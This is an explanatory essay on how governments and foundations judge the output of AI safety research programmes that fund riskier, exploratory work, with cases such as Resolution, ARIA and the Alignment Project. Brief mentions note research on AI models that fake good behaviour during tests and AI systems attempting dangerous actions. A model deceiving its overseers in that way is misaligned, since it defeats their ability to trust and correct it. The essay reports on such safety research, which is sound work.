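# Measuring the Output of AI Safety Research Programmes When They Take On Riskier Research

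## What a safety research programme produces and who judges it

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. A large part of the field is alignment research, the study of how to build AI that does what people intend and leaves them in control of it. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives roughly this definition. The wider field also covers misuse and accidents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes alongside autonomous AI agents in a list of research problems. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the list.

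Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies fund AI safety research through programmes, which are sets of projects that share a budget and a stated aim. Since 2025, some of these funders have put more money into exploratory research, whose range of possible results is wider and less well known than that of the available alternatives. This is also called riskier research, where the risk is that a project yields nothing or takes years to yield anything, not that the research is dangerous.

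A programme that takes on riskier research may go through an output dip, a period in which it produces fewer papers and tools. Whoever controls the budget must then decide whether the dip is a consequence of pursuing better work or a sign of trouble. Nobody appears to have measured an output dip in an AI safety programme. Most of the causal evidence comes from science funding in general, and it is uncertain how well that evidence applies to AI safety.

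### Who can end a programme

An overseer is whoever can continue, change or end a programme. In government that is usually a minister, who answers to a legislature. The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research worldwide that UK AISI launched in July 2025, began under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's (2026) statement on accounting, the department's most senior official was personally accountable to Parliament for safeguarding its public funds. Ministers also explain themselves to parliamentary committees. When the government renamed the institute from "AI Safety" to "AI Security" in February 2025, the minister, Kyle (2025), told the chair of the Commons science committee in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks.

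Overseers of this kind can change before a project ends. Andy Burnham's new government has disbanded DSIT. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the institute is moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UK Research and Innovation, a public funder that also backs the Alignment Project, goes to a new business department. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, complained that a new organisation like this needs twelve months to settle, during which about three generations of frontier AI models appear. A three-year project that began under DSIT will therefore report its results to people who did not approve it.

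Foundations have shorter chains of approval. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna has led the couple's giving since 2011, as Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts, but staff judge individual grants. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

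Those staff increasingly do more than choose among applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of them, describes a shift toward finding a gap in the field, recruiting a founder to fill it and helping the new organisation start. The team closed an open call for proposals to make room for this work. The post also claims that staff are better placed to judge results because they have watched the effects of hundreds of grants since 2015 and have private information about grantees. That may well be true, but the people who judge a project may also be the people who thought of it, and outsiders cannot check the private information.

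In a company the overseer is management, and above management a board. OpenAI's board is unusual because a nonprofit's directors remain in charge of the for-profit business, under an agreement with regulators described in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* draws a fairly sharp line between the research the company keeps and the research it would like others to do. The company keeps work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing and is closely tied to building and releasing products. It leaves conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas, which may not fit any one company's plans, to independent teams. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, for such research, and says that the money has no influence on which projects the fund selects. A company can therefore help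 pay for exploratory research that a minister oversees.

### Inputs, measured output and outcomes

People tend to confuse three quantities when judging a research programme: inputs, measured output and outcome. Inputs are resources such as money, staff and computing time. Measured output is what the programme's overseers count, such as papers, citations, software, gains on benchmarks and promised results delivered on time. The outcome is the programme's effect on the problem it exists to solve, which for AI safety is the risk from AI systems.

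An old experiment at OpenAI shows the difference between them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked there on a training method called debate, described it in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In debate, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that the honest side has the advantage. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired, tested the idea with people instead of models. They debated physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problem's context. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but then found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who really knew of a mistake would point to it.

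The inputs were the salaries and the debaters' hours. The output was a clear description of an obstacle, now known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. An overseer would have scored it as a success if they were counting findings, but as a failure if they were counting working methods. The outcome depends on whether companies train their models differently because they know about the obstacle, and on whether that makes the models safer. Irving says the field still has no good solution to the problem.

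Even when research goes as planned, its output is far from the intended outcome. Irving said that if his new organisation, Resolution, succeeded, it would hand over proofs and small experiments showing that one training algorithm overcomes a given obstacle and another does not. An AI company would then have to try the better algorithm at scale, on systems whose details Resolution cannot see, so the outcome depends on a decision that neither the researchers nor their funder can make.

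Inputs are much easier to see than results, so funders can be tempted to use them as a substitute. Coefficient Giving openly calls its spending totals a proxy for the number of good opportunities it is finding. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising appeal from a platform for small, fast grants, goes further. It argues that because giving depends on hits, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its example is a $143,000 grant in August 2023 that helped to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution and so shared in a $160 million grant. But the larger grant is another input. It is useful evidence that a second funder thought well of the researchers, but it is not yet evidence about the risk from AI.

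Another difficulty with the Timaeus example is that capable founders might have found money elsewhere, in which case some of their later success would have come without Manifund. A selection effect is the part of a difference in results that comes from whom a funder chose rather than from what the funding did for them. It arises from screening, the steps a funder or company uses to choose some projects and people and reject others.

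### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These are the funder's own figures. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a volunteer digest, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, which is a best guess based on public grant lists and has a different scope. The digest also projects that other funders will give more. For example, it projects that giving by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will rise from about $60 million to $350 million in 2026. That projection doubles the figure for the first half of the year, so it could easily be too high or too low.

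Totals like these record growth but don't show a move toward exploratory work. Particular grants can show such a move, and the clearest case is Resolution. Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus founded it as a nonprofit in June 2026 under the name Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) called its portfolio "under-resourced research bets". Irving, until then chief scientist at UK AISI, leads the research. Resolution is the largest exploratory programme in philanthropy, and part of its leadership came from the team that had run the government's Alignment Project.

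In its launch announcement, Resolution says it aims for "higher confidence", by which it means principled reasons to expect that good behaviour seen in tests will persist in situations researchers cannot control. It wants to have those reasons before anyone trains a system far more capable than people. One route is a better scientific account of how neural networks learn. Another is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure converges on a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. The founders hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as they can. They do not expect to prove it for real neural networks. They describe the portfolio as a mixture of theoretical and empirical bets, "all of which could fail", and say they know of no single approach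 that is highly likely to work.

Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to this work in July 2026, its largest AI safety grant, six weeks after the first conversation. According to Resolution's announcement, $108 million of that is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Both conditions concern inputs, and nothing in the announcement ties the money to a research result. That is defensible for research this risky, but it leaves open what would count as failure. By early August the organisation had nearly 30 staff and was advertising for an operations chief whose duties would include helping to "sustain a culture of celebrating negative research results", according to the notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

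The Alignment Project spreads its money far more thinly. It had raised £27 million (Resolution's founders, who ran it, say £30 million) by the time it announced its first 60 projects, which it chose after expert review. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. Applicants must address one of two questions set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. The grantees come from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields that have had little to do with AI safety. For instance, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability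 distribution, which could make the results of training easier to predict.

In the same period, plenty of other funding moved toward work that is quicker or easier to measure. Thinking Machines, an AI company, began offering grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits in August 2026. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests contained experiments, such as fine-tuning a model to improve its defensive cyber skills while improving its offensive ones as little as possible. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) quotes the deputy director of TRAILS, an American university institute with a $20 million federal award, describing a transition from "cutting-edge research and scholarship to research with significant impact". ARIA, a British public agency that backs the Alignment Project, changed the direction of one of its own AI safety programmes.

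Coefficient Giving funded work in both directions. Alongside its funding for Resolution, it set aside $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress through benchmarks and data. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for experiments on models that fake good behaviour. Coefficient Giving also has a team that plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. Resolution's founders think that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them empirical. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI's account of its own division of labour fits the claim reasonably well.

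### Two projects and four positions

An overseer might compare two projects that cost the same. The safe one has an 80% chance of producing one result worth 1 after a year, and the risky one has a 20% chance of producing one result worth 10 after three years. Multiplying each chance by the worth of the result gives expected values of 0.8 and 2, so money spent on risky projects buys two and a half times as much expected value.

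An overseer who counts results will reach the opposite conclusion and prefer the safe projects four to one. Ten safe projects produce eight results on average, and ten risky ones produce two, neither of which arrives before the end of the third year. The example stipulates that a result is worth 1 or 10, but AI safety has no agreed unit for measuring that worth, which is why overseers count results.

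The risky project's advantage also depends on some assumptions. If researchers' time is scarce rather than money, one team could complete three safe projects in the three years that a risky one takes. Their combined expected value would be 2.4, slightly more than the risky project's 2. Timing also matters, because Coefficient Giving and Resolution both think that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years. If a safe result always comes in time to be useful, and a result in year three does so with probability *p*, the risky project is worth 2*p* and beats a single safe project only if *p* is above 0.4.

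People who think about research funding have drawn four main conclusions from problems like this. Some would require every programme to produce results that an overseer can count at regular intervals, because otherwise nobody can tell slow progress from none. Others believe that most of the value of research comes from a few rare successes, so they would have the overseer wait for these and tolerate many failures. Supporters of the ARPA model, named after the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, want programme directors to have wide discretion, review projects often against milestones (results agreed in advance, each with a due date, that trigger a review if missed), and cancel projects that are not working. Advocates of mission-oriented innovation policy, which organises public research around a stated goal for society instead of a discipline or an industry, would judge the whole programme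 by whether it brings that goal closer.

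## The case for holding programmes to counted results

Most taxpayers and ministers cannot tell a good proof about AI training from a bad one, but they can check whether a programme delivered what it promised. This is the starting point for people who want regular, countable results from every programme. They can accept that experts know more than any count shows, but they worry that the experts often have a stake in the answer. A count lets people outside the field check the experts' verdict.

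The director of an exploratory programme can reasonably warn that most of its projects will fail. But if she then treats each failure as a sign of ambition, nothing could show that the money was badly spent.

How much an overseer can learn from failures depends on the success rate the director claimed beforehand. Suppose she runs ten independent projects and claims that each has a 20% chance of success. If she is right, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A worthless programme would certainly produce ten failures, so that record is about nine times as likely from a worthless programme as from one that fits her claim. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the programme. If she had claimed only a 2% chance, ten failures would have been 82% likely even if her claim were correct, and the overseer would learn almost nothing from them. If she had named no figure,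 she could pick one afterwards to suit the result. An overseer can therefore hold a programme with a low success rate to counted results, as long as the programme states in advance how few successes would be too few, and by when.

### ARIA's ten years

Britain has argued about this since it set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which helps to fund the Alignment Project. ARIA is modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency. Dominic Cummings, who championed the idea as Boris Johnson's chief adviser, wanted it to have "extreme freedom" from the rest of government. Ministers said that high-risk research requires patience and proposed a ten-year grace period before anyone could dissolve the agency, according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021). ARIA began with £800 million over five years, and the government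 has since promised it £1.2 billion over the next four.

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* protects ARIA mainly from closure during its first decade. Grove (2026), in *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, describes the protection more broadly, as allowing ARIA to avoid ministerial review for that period. But ministers may attach conditions to ARIA's grants, including a condition that it repay the money. ARIA must also give ministers the information they request in connection with their functions towards it, so a minister could already ask for counted results.

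Members of the public have fewer rights, because ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a public body. According to a House of Lords briefing, MPs raised concerns about the exemption while considering the bill. The Data Brief's *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022) reports that the responsible department then tried to withhold the evidence behind the exemption, until the Information Commissioner decided that it was not entitled to. Experts quoted in openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) thought the released papers confirmed that the government's case was weak. The campaign group Unlock Democracy pointed out that DARPA has no such exemption under American law, even though it works on national security.

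George Freeman, a former science minister and now deputy chair of the Commons science committee, supported ARIA because he wanted one funder whose staff did not have to fill in Treasury forms every six months. But he told Grove that ARIA must answer to the minister and Parliament for its strategy, criteria and performance, and that its chair and board should appear before the Public Accounts and science committees. He said he was not asking for ministerial control.

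Freeman is asking for explanations, which an agency can give without counting anything. But MPs who question ARIA about a programme such as its £69 million neuroscience one will need something to compare with what they heard the year before, or they will mostly be judging how well the chair speaks.

ARIA's leaders reply that they already publish summaries of every project they fund, and that short-term results are the wrong test. Ilan Gur, the founding chief executive, argued that a single breakthrough as big as ChatGPT or the weight-loss drug Ozempic would justify the investment. Pippy James, the chief product officer, thinks that success comparable to DARPA's "should be obvious". That may be right, but it does little to help an overseer judge progress in year three.

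ARIA is also introducing interim measures of the communities it builds, the technologies that emerge and the capital that follows. James reported that 15 companies had started through ARIA and that another nine had set up a British headquarters after working with it. Outsiders can verify numbers like these, which is better than waiting for a breakthrough, but they are hard to interpret unless ARIA also says how many companies it expected for the money.

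### Did DARPA speed anything up?

Much of ARIA's political support rests on DARPA's reputation. Terence Kealey, a former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham who writes about research policy, doubts that anyone has tested that reputation. He told Grove that American defence research is so large that something was bound to come of it, and that the real question is whether DARPA made technology advance faster than it would have without the agency.

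Kealey's example is the internet, which DARPA often claims to have invented through its Arpanet project of the late 1960s. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had already independently developed the underlying technique, packet switching, which sends data in small blocks that can travel separately. Because two people had invented it separately, somebody would likely have built such a network eventually without ARPA, though we can't infer how much later. Kealey has therefore shown that the internet is weaker evidence for DARPA's importance than people think, but not that DARPA made no difference.

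He also worries that grants to private companies replace research those companies would have paid for themselves, and cites German data as evidence. About 40% of ARIA's money goes outside universities, often to start-ups.

The fullest support for Kealey's complaint is a study centred on research funding at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Grove dates it to 2019, but it first appeared as a working paper by Piore, Colatat and Reynolds (2015), *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding*. They describe DARPA as "very resistant to systematic evaluation" and give two reasons. The first is that DARPA would not supply the data they needed to list its projects and measure the resulting patents and citations. DARPA argued that it should be judged by its contribution to the mission of the armed forces, a mission that Piore and colleagues note is notoriously hard to define.

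The other reason is that it is unclear how to evaluate such an agency. The true cost of a DARPA project is the research the money could have paid for instead, and nobody can know what that would have produced. On the benefit side, a few successes changed everyday life so much that their value seems almost unlimited. The paper concludes that DARPA is right on one point, that patents and citations cannot capture its mission.

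An extensive earlier evaluation, a three-volume history of about forty DARPA projects, includes most of the famous successes but leaves out projects that DARPA considered and rejected, started and abandoned, or merged into others. It therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate. Manifund's claim that a few successes can prove the value of its grants has the same weakness.

Since DARPA would not help, Piore and colleagues used MIT's own records of outside funding from 1997 to 2008. They linked each award to later patents, licences and start-ups, and reported that DARPA did better than every other agency on all these measures. Their tables support part of that claim:

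| Awards at MIT, 1997–2008 | DARPA | National Science Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of awards | 519 | 2,988 |
| Share of awards that led to a patent | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Funding per patent | $7.12 million | $6.48 million |
| Funding per associated start-up | $54.5 million | $83.6 million |

A DARPA award was over four times as likely to lead to a patent, but it was nearly four times as large on average. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most of its research through peer review, and the Navy both produced slightly more patents per dollar than DARPA, though DARPA led on start-ups per dollar.

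This example supports counting fairly well. The authors made a strong claim about DARPA, and anyone can use their tables to find where it fails, which nobody can do with the history of forty projects. But the figures do not answer Kealey's argument, because some of these researchers would have produced patents whoever funded them. The ranking also depends on whether one divides by awards or by dollars, so an agency that chooses its own measure has some influence over its result.

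### The auditors' view

Both sides of the argument can quote *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises government spending for Parliament. The report examined how UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, managed £6.0 billion of grants in 2023–24.

The auditors found that none of UKRI's formal objectives were specific, measurable or tied to a date. One, for example, was for UKRI to be "the unified voice" for strengthening British research. UKRI's board had a scorecard with more than 100 metrics, but its quarterly reports tracked progress against only ten targets, and all ten concerned spending, levels of activity or UKRI's own administration. They included the size of its operational staff and the number of days it took to decide on an application. The auditors could see improvement on some measures,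 but could not tell whether it was enough. DSIT told them it was drafting measurable objectives.

The same auditors thought that UKRI might be too cautious. Its official policy on risk in research grants is "open" to "bold", the two highest of five levels. When the National Audit Office surveyed 22 staff who influence funding decisions, 14 said that UKRI had never told them this policy, and 17 thought that in practice UKRI was "cautious" or "minimalist". The sample is small, but UKRI itself had identified these staff as decision-makers. The auditors recommended that UKRI give clearer guidance and find out what was discouraging bolder decisions.

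They saw no conflict between the two criticisms because they wanted UKRI to measure its portfolio as a whole. They accepted that transformative results usually come from a few outliers, so one project's failure does not mean that funding it was a bad decision. UKRI already leans this way, as it commissions evaluations for programmes worth more than £20 million and for some that are novel or contentious, while its average competitive grant is about £0.5 million. If UK AISI used the same size threshold for the Alignment Project, it would evaluate the £27 million fund but not the far smaller grants within it. If someone had set a target for it, a fund of 60 projects could then meet that target even if many of the projects failed.

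### What counting does well, and what it may spoil

Counts are cheap to collect because researchers with UKRI grants already report their publications, tools and other results online once a year. Counts are also comparable over time as long as nobody changes the definitions, which matters when overseers change. The officials who inherit the Alignment Project may never have met its researchers, but they could compare its third year with its first. Finally, a favoured team can explain a low count but cannot raise it by arguing. A count can have all these advantages and still measure the wrong thing, since papers or benchmark gains may not reveal anything about the risk from AI.

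The main objection is that researchers choose work that raises the count. The two projects compared earlier show why this is a particular danger for exploratory research. A researcher who does three of the safe one-year projects in a row has a 99% chance of at least one result by the end of the third year. A researcher who takes the risky project has a 20% chance of its larger result and nothing to report in the meantime. If their funding depends on having something to show, both will choose safe projects, even if the overseer would rather have the larger result.

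Steven Chu, the physicist who set up ARPA-E, an American energy agency modelled partly on DARPA, told Grove that researchers tend to do whatever is sure to work, so that they get a good progress report and keep their funding. ARPA-E tried to prevent this by making its managers look closely at the work every quarter. Chu ran the department that housed the agency and has long experience of laboratories, but his account is one administrator's observation, not a measurement.

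The findings on UKRI also complicate the objection. Its formal objectives were unmeasurable, yet most of the staff surveyed thought its decisions were cautious. In focus groups they mentioned the reputational risk of contentious projects, tight budgets that left less room for failure, and a culture of risk aversion among academics that may influence peer review. Researchers still had to report their publications every year, so some counting remained, but removing a funder's own targets is evidently not enough to make it take more risks.

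Defenders of counting also reply that without agreed measures, people still judge programmes, but by reputation. When Donald Trump tried to cut ARPA-E's budget to zero in 2017, Congress kept funding it. Chu gives much of the credit to the agency's reputation for attracting private money ($1.8 billion between 2009 and 2016) and to admirers such as Fred Smith, the founder of FedEx, who called it the best American research programme he had ever seen.

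The private money can be counted, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Chu says investors came to ARPA-E's conferences because they were not well equipped to evaluate technology themselves and valued the judgement of the agency's scientists. If so, their investment partly reflects ARPA-E's own opinion of its projects. ARIA will face the same problem with its measure of capital flows.

A bad reputation can also hurt a programme. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, has received £200 million since 2015. In 2025 some of its staff complained to the charity regulator about spending decisions that lacked "measurable outcomes", and a Labour-aligned think tank, the Centre for British Progress, accused the institute of spreading its research too thinly and drifting from its technical purpose. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, made continued funding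 conditional on the institute adopting national security as one of three priorities. If the institute and its funder had agreed years earlier on what the money should produce, the results would have either helped the institute defend itself or given its critics a stronger case sooner.

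## The case for waiting for rare large successes

It is hard to write an agreement on what the funding should produce if most of a programme's value will come from one project in twenty and nobody knows which one. People who see research this way think early counts of output reveal little about a programme. They also worry that an overseer who punishes early failures will drive researchers back to low-risk projects.

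Coefficient Giving has worked on this principle for ten years. In 2016, then called Open Philanthropy, it said in a post on "hits-based giving" that it was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough. It suspected that the best philanthropy was a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

*How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a proposal to check the funder's record, describes hits-based giving as an approach in which 90% of grants have no impact. That overstates it, because the funder, Coefficient Giving, was willing to accept a 90% risk of no impact on a single grant but didn't predict that rate for all its grants. It now expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. Checking the record is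 still a sensible aim, but an overseer needs a numerical forecast, such as three hits in fifty grants, because "a few" is too vague to check results against.

Coefficient Giving supports its approach with historical case studies, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's investment in agricultural research, which set off the Green Revolution in crop yields. Like the history of DARPA's famous projects, these cases can't show how often such risky investments succeed.

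### What a blank record means

In the earlier example, one risky success is worth as much as ten safe ones. Ten risky projects therefore do at least as well as ten safe ones unless all the risky ones fail, which has an 11% chance of happening. But an overseer who compares the two portfolios after two years will see about eight results from the safe projects and none from the risky ones.

Funding riskier projects requires a larger portfolio as well as more patience. If each project has a 5% chance of success, a portfolio of ten has a 60% chance of producing no successes, while a portfolio of sixty has a 5% chance. The Alignment Project has 60 grants, so it would probably produce at least one success at that success rate.

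These figures assume that projects fail independently, which may be wrong. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, point out that it is hard to tell how closely the prospects of different research paths are linked. Resolution calls its work a portfolio of bets, but if several of the bets require that a simplified mathematical account be close enough to real AI training, they could easily fail together.

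Ilan Gur applies the same argument to a public agency when he claims that one breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT would justify ARIA. He is probably right about the value. If such a breakthrough were worth £40 billion to Britain, ARIA would need only a 2% chance of causing one to break even on its first £800 million. But nobody can tell from a few years of failures whether the chance is 2% or 0.2%. ARIA's Pippy James told Grove that if everything went exactly as expected, the agency would be very unlikely to have the impact it was designed for. A high failure rate isn't necessarily a good sign, though, even if a very low one would be a bad sign.

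The belief that a few results matter far more than the rest has decent support. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites studies which found that major breakthroughs are infrequent and that research outcomes are heavily skewed. Franzoni and Veugelers describe research which found that papers citing journals never before cited together are more likely than others to become highly cited, and also more likely to receive few citations or none. On average these papers receive more citations, though they take longer to become highly cited.

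But novelty is a poor guide to which projects will be large successes. Franzoni and Veugelers review another study, which found that the most cited papers are largely conventional, with a small unusual element. They stress that many risky or novel proposals have no real potential for a breakthrough. Waiting makes sense only if the portfolio contains some projects with that potential.

### Why pay for failure?

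*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) uses a mathematical model to show why rewarding success, the usual way to motivate people, can backfire when a funder wants exploration.

The model has a funder and a researcher who work together for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the researcher can use a known method, try a new one, or do nothing useful. In Manso's worked example, the known method succeeds 50% of the time and doing nothing useful 25% of the time. The new method has an expected success rate of only 30% at first. One success would raise that estimate to 70%, and one failure would lower it to about 13%. A researcher who explores therefore tries the new method first, keeps it if it works, and returns to the known method if it fails.

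The funder sees the successes and failures but not which method the researcher used. If the funder pays for success in the first period, the researcher has a reason to choose the known method, which succeeds more often. The best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for early success on its own.

Manso's formulas give the payments below when both methods take the same effort. Payments are in units of the researcher's cost of effort for one period.

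| First period, then second | Total payment | Chance if the researcher explores | Chance with the known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 13.3 | 21% | 25% |
| Failure, success | 4.7 | 35% | 25% |
| Failure, failure | 0.7 | 35% | 25% |
| Success, failure | 0 | 9% | 25% |

A researcher who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The last two columns show why. Two failures are more likely from a researcher who explored than from one who played safe. A success followed by a failure is much less likely from an explorer, because a new method that works once will probably work again.

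The payment for early failure has to stay small because a researcher who does nothing also fails most of the time. The large payment for two successes discourages idleness.

Most funders could not pay a bonus for failure, but they can achieve something similar by renewing a grant after a first attempt fails. In Manso's model, the prospect of worthwhile work in the second period also encourages the researcher to take a risk in the first.

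This works only if the researcher believes the funder will keep the promise. Manso proves that a series of one-period contracts can't match the long-term one, and that in some cases no such series produces exploration at all. With the numbers above, short contracts fail unless the new method takes less than about 28% of the effort of the known one. ARIA's legal protection from closure in its first decade is roughly this kind of commitment. The Alignment Project's researchers have less to rely on, since the department that launched their fund no longer exists.

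Even a sincere promise to tolerate failure may not persuade people. Manso retells how Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained that they were trying to sell themselves to the bank, which wouldn't accept them if they failed too often. Senior executives considered raising the target to 40%.

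An overseer can keep monitoring the work while waiting for a large success. Manso concludes that the funder must give prompt feedback, without a penalty attached, because an explorer needs to know whether the first attempt worked before deciding what to do next. He also finds that the threat of cancellation discourages idleness but makes the known method more attractive, because that method is less likely to fail early. Whether the threat helps depends on whether idleness or the known method is the stronger temptation.

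A funder that can see which method the researcher is using has less need to wait for rare large successes, because it can pay for exploration directly. Coefficient Giving's specialist staff can probably see this better than a minister can.

Manso's contract is a way to get researchers to explore, but in his example exploring isn't worthwhile over two periods. The explorer can expect 0.86 successes, compared with 1 for a researcher who sticks to the known method. If the work continued and the explorer kept whichever method looked better after the first period, the explorer's expected total would be higher only from the fifth period. Manso adds that it is worth giving up more early output when a whole team can use what one member discovers. This applies to published safety research, which any AI company can use.

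### The Howard Hughes comparison

Manso also helped test these ideas on working scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder. HHMI, an American charity, funds biomedical scientists for long periods, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH reviews grants more often and expects researchers to deliver what they proposed.

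HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing well, so a simple comparison with other scientists would overstate the effect of its funding. The economists therefore compared HHMI investigators with scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators, and measured how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

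"Incentives and Creativity" estimated that appointment as a Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator increased a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and their number of papers in the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops, defined as papers cited less than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment.

The increase in flops is some evidence that HHMI investigators took more risks, because picking better scientists might be expected to produce more hits and fewer flops. But the investigators also published more papers overall, and flops rose by a slightly smaller percentage than total papers. On these figures, the share of their papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share that became hits rose by about 40%. This makes the evidence of greater risk-taking weaker than the count of flops suggests. The study also doesn't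 show an output dip, since total output went up.

Franzoni and Veugelers note, as the economists themselves did, that the results may reflect how HHMI selects people, the length of its grants, or its willingness to fund work without preliminary results. A funder that copied only the longer grants might not get the same effect. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would scale, since HHMI concentrates on a narrow elite. Nor is a highly cited paper about cells evidence that a similar grant would produce a method for making AI safe.

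Other research suggests that funders do punish early risk-taking. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a 2025 study of the NIH's most common type of grant, which found that projects whose first results reflected greater risk-taking had a renewal rate 4% to 9.5% lower. They also describe a study of the European Research Council in which early-career scientists who were rejected but could apply again cut back on highly novel work. Successful applicants mostly carried on as before.

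Job security seems to have the opposite effect, since scholars produce more novel work after they get tenure. These findings fit Manso's account, although a scientist who loses a competition has not been punished for a failed experiment. Schweiger and colleagues think more studies are needed to confirm and explain the evidence on competitive funding and risky research.

### Is there time to wait?

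The most serious objection to patience in AI safety is that a late discovery may no longer be useful if companies have already built the systems it was meant to make safe, whereas a discovery about cells is usually still useful if it arrives five years late. Some people who fund long-term work share this worry. The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving now expects transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, sooner than before, largely because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI companies' revenue growth and the rise of AI systems that write software on their own.

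If safe results always arrive in time, the risky project in the running example is better only when its result has more than a 40% chance of arriving in time.

Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. In July 2026, Metaculus, a public forecasting site, forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the first general AI system for October 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

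Each of these dates can only approximate a deadline for safety research, because nobody knows how capable AI must become before a particular result is needed. For each date, the table assumes a 50% chance that the deadline will have passed by then. It counts from October 2026 and assumes that the deadline, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year.

| Assumed median deadline | Result after 1 year is in time | Result after 3 years is in time | Result after 10 years is in time |
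|---|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | 69% | 33% | 3% |
| October 2032 | 89% | 71% | 31% |
| 2050 | 97% | 92% | 75% |

The three-year project passes the 40% test comfortably with the two later dates and fails it with the earliest. But the test is too strict when the deadline is that close, because safe results can also arrive too late. With a median of August 2028, the safe project is worth about 0.55 and the risky one about 0.66, so the risky one is still slightly better. A ten-year project passes only with the 2050 date. Companies also need time to put results into practice, which effectively lengthens every project.

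A shortage of researchers may weaken the case for waiting more than the deadline does. Coefficient Giving thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, the risky project has to beat three safe ones. Even with no deadline, its result would have to be worth more than 12, instead of the 10 in the example. With a median deadline of August 2028, it would have to be worth about 18, because the team doing safe projects delivers some of its results early.

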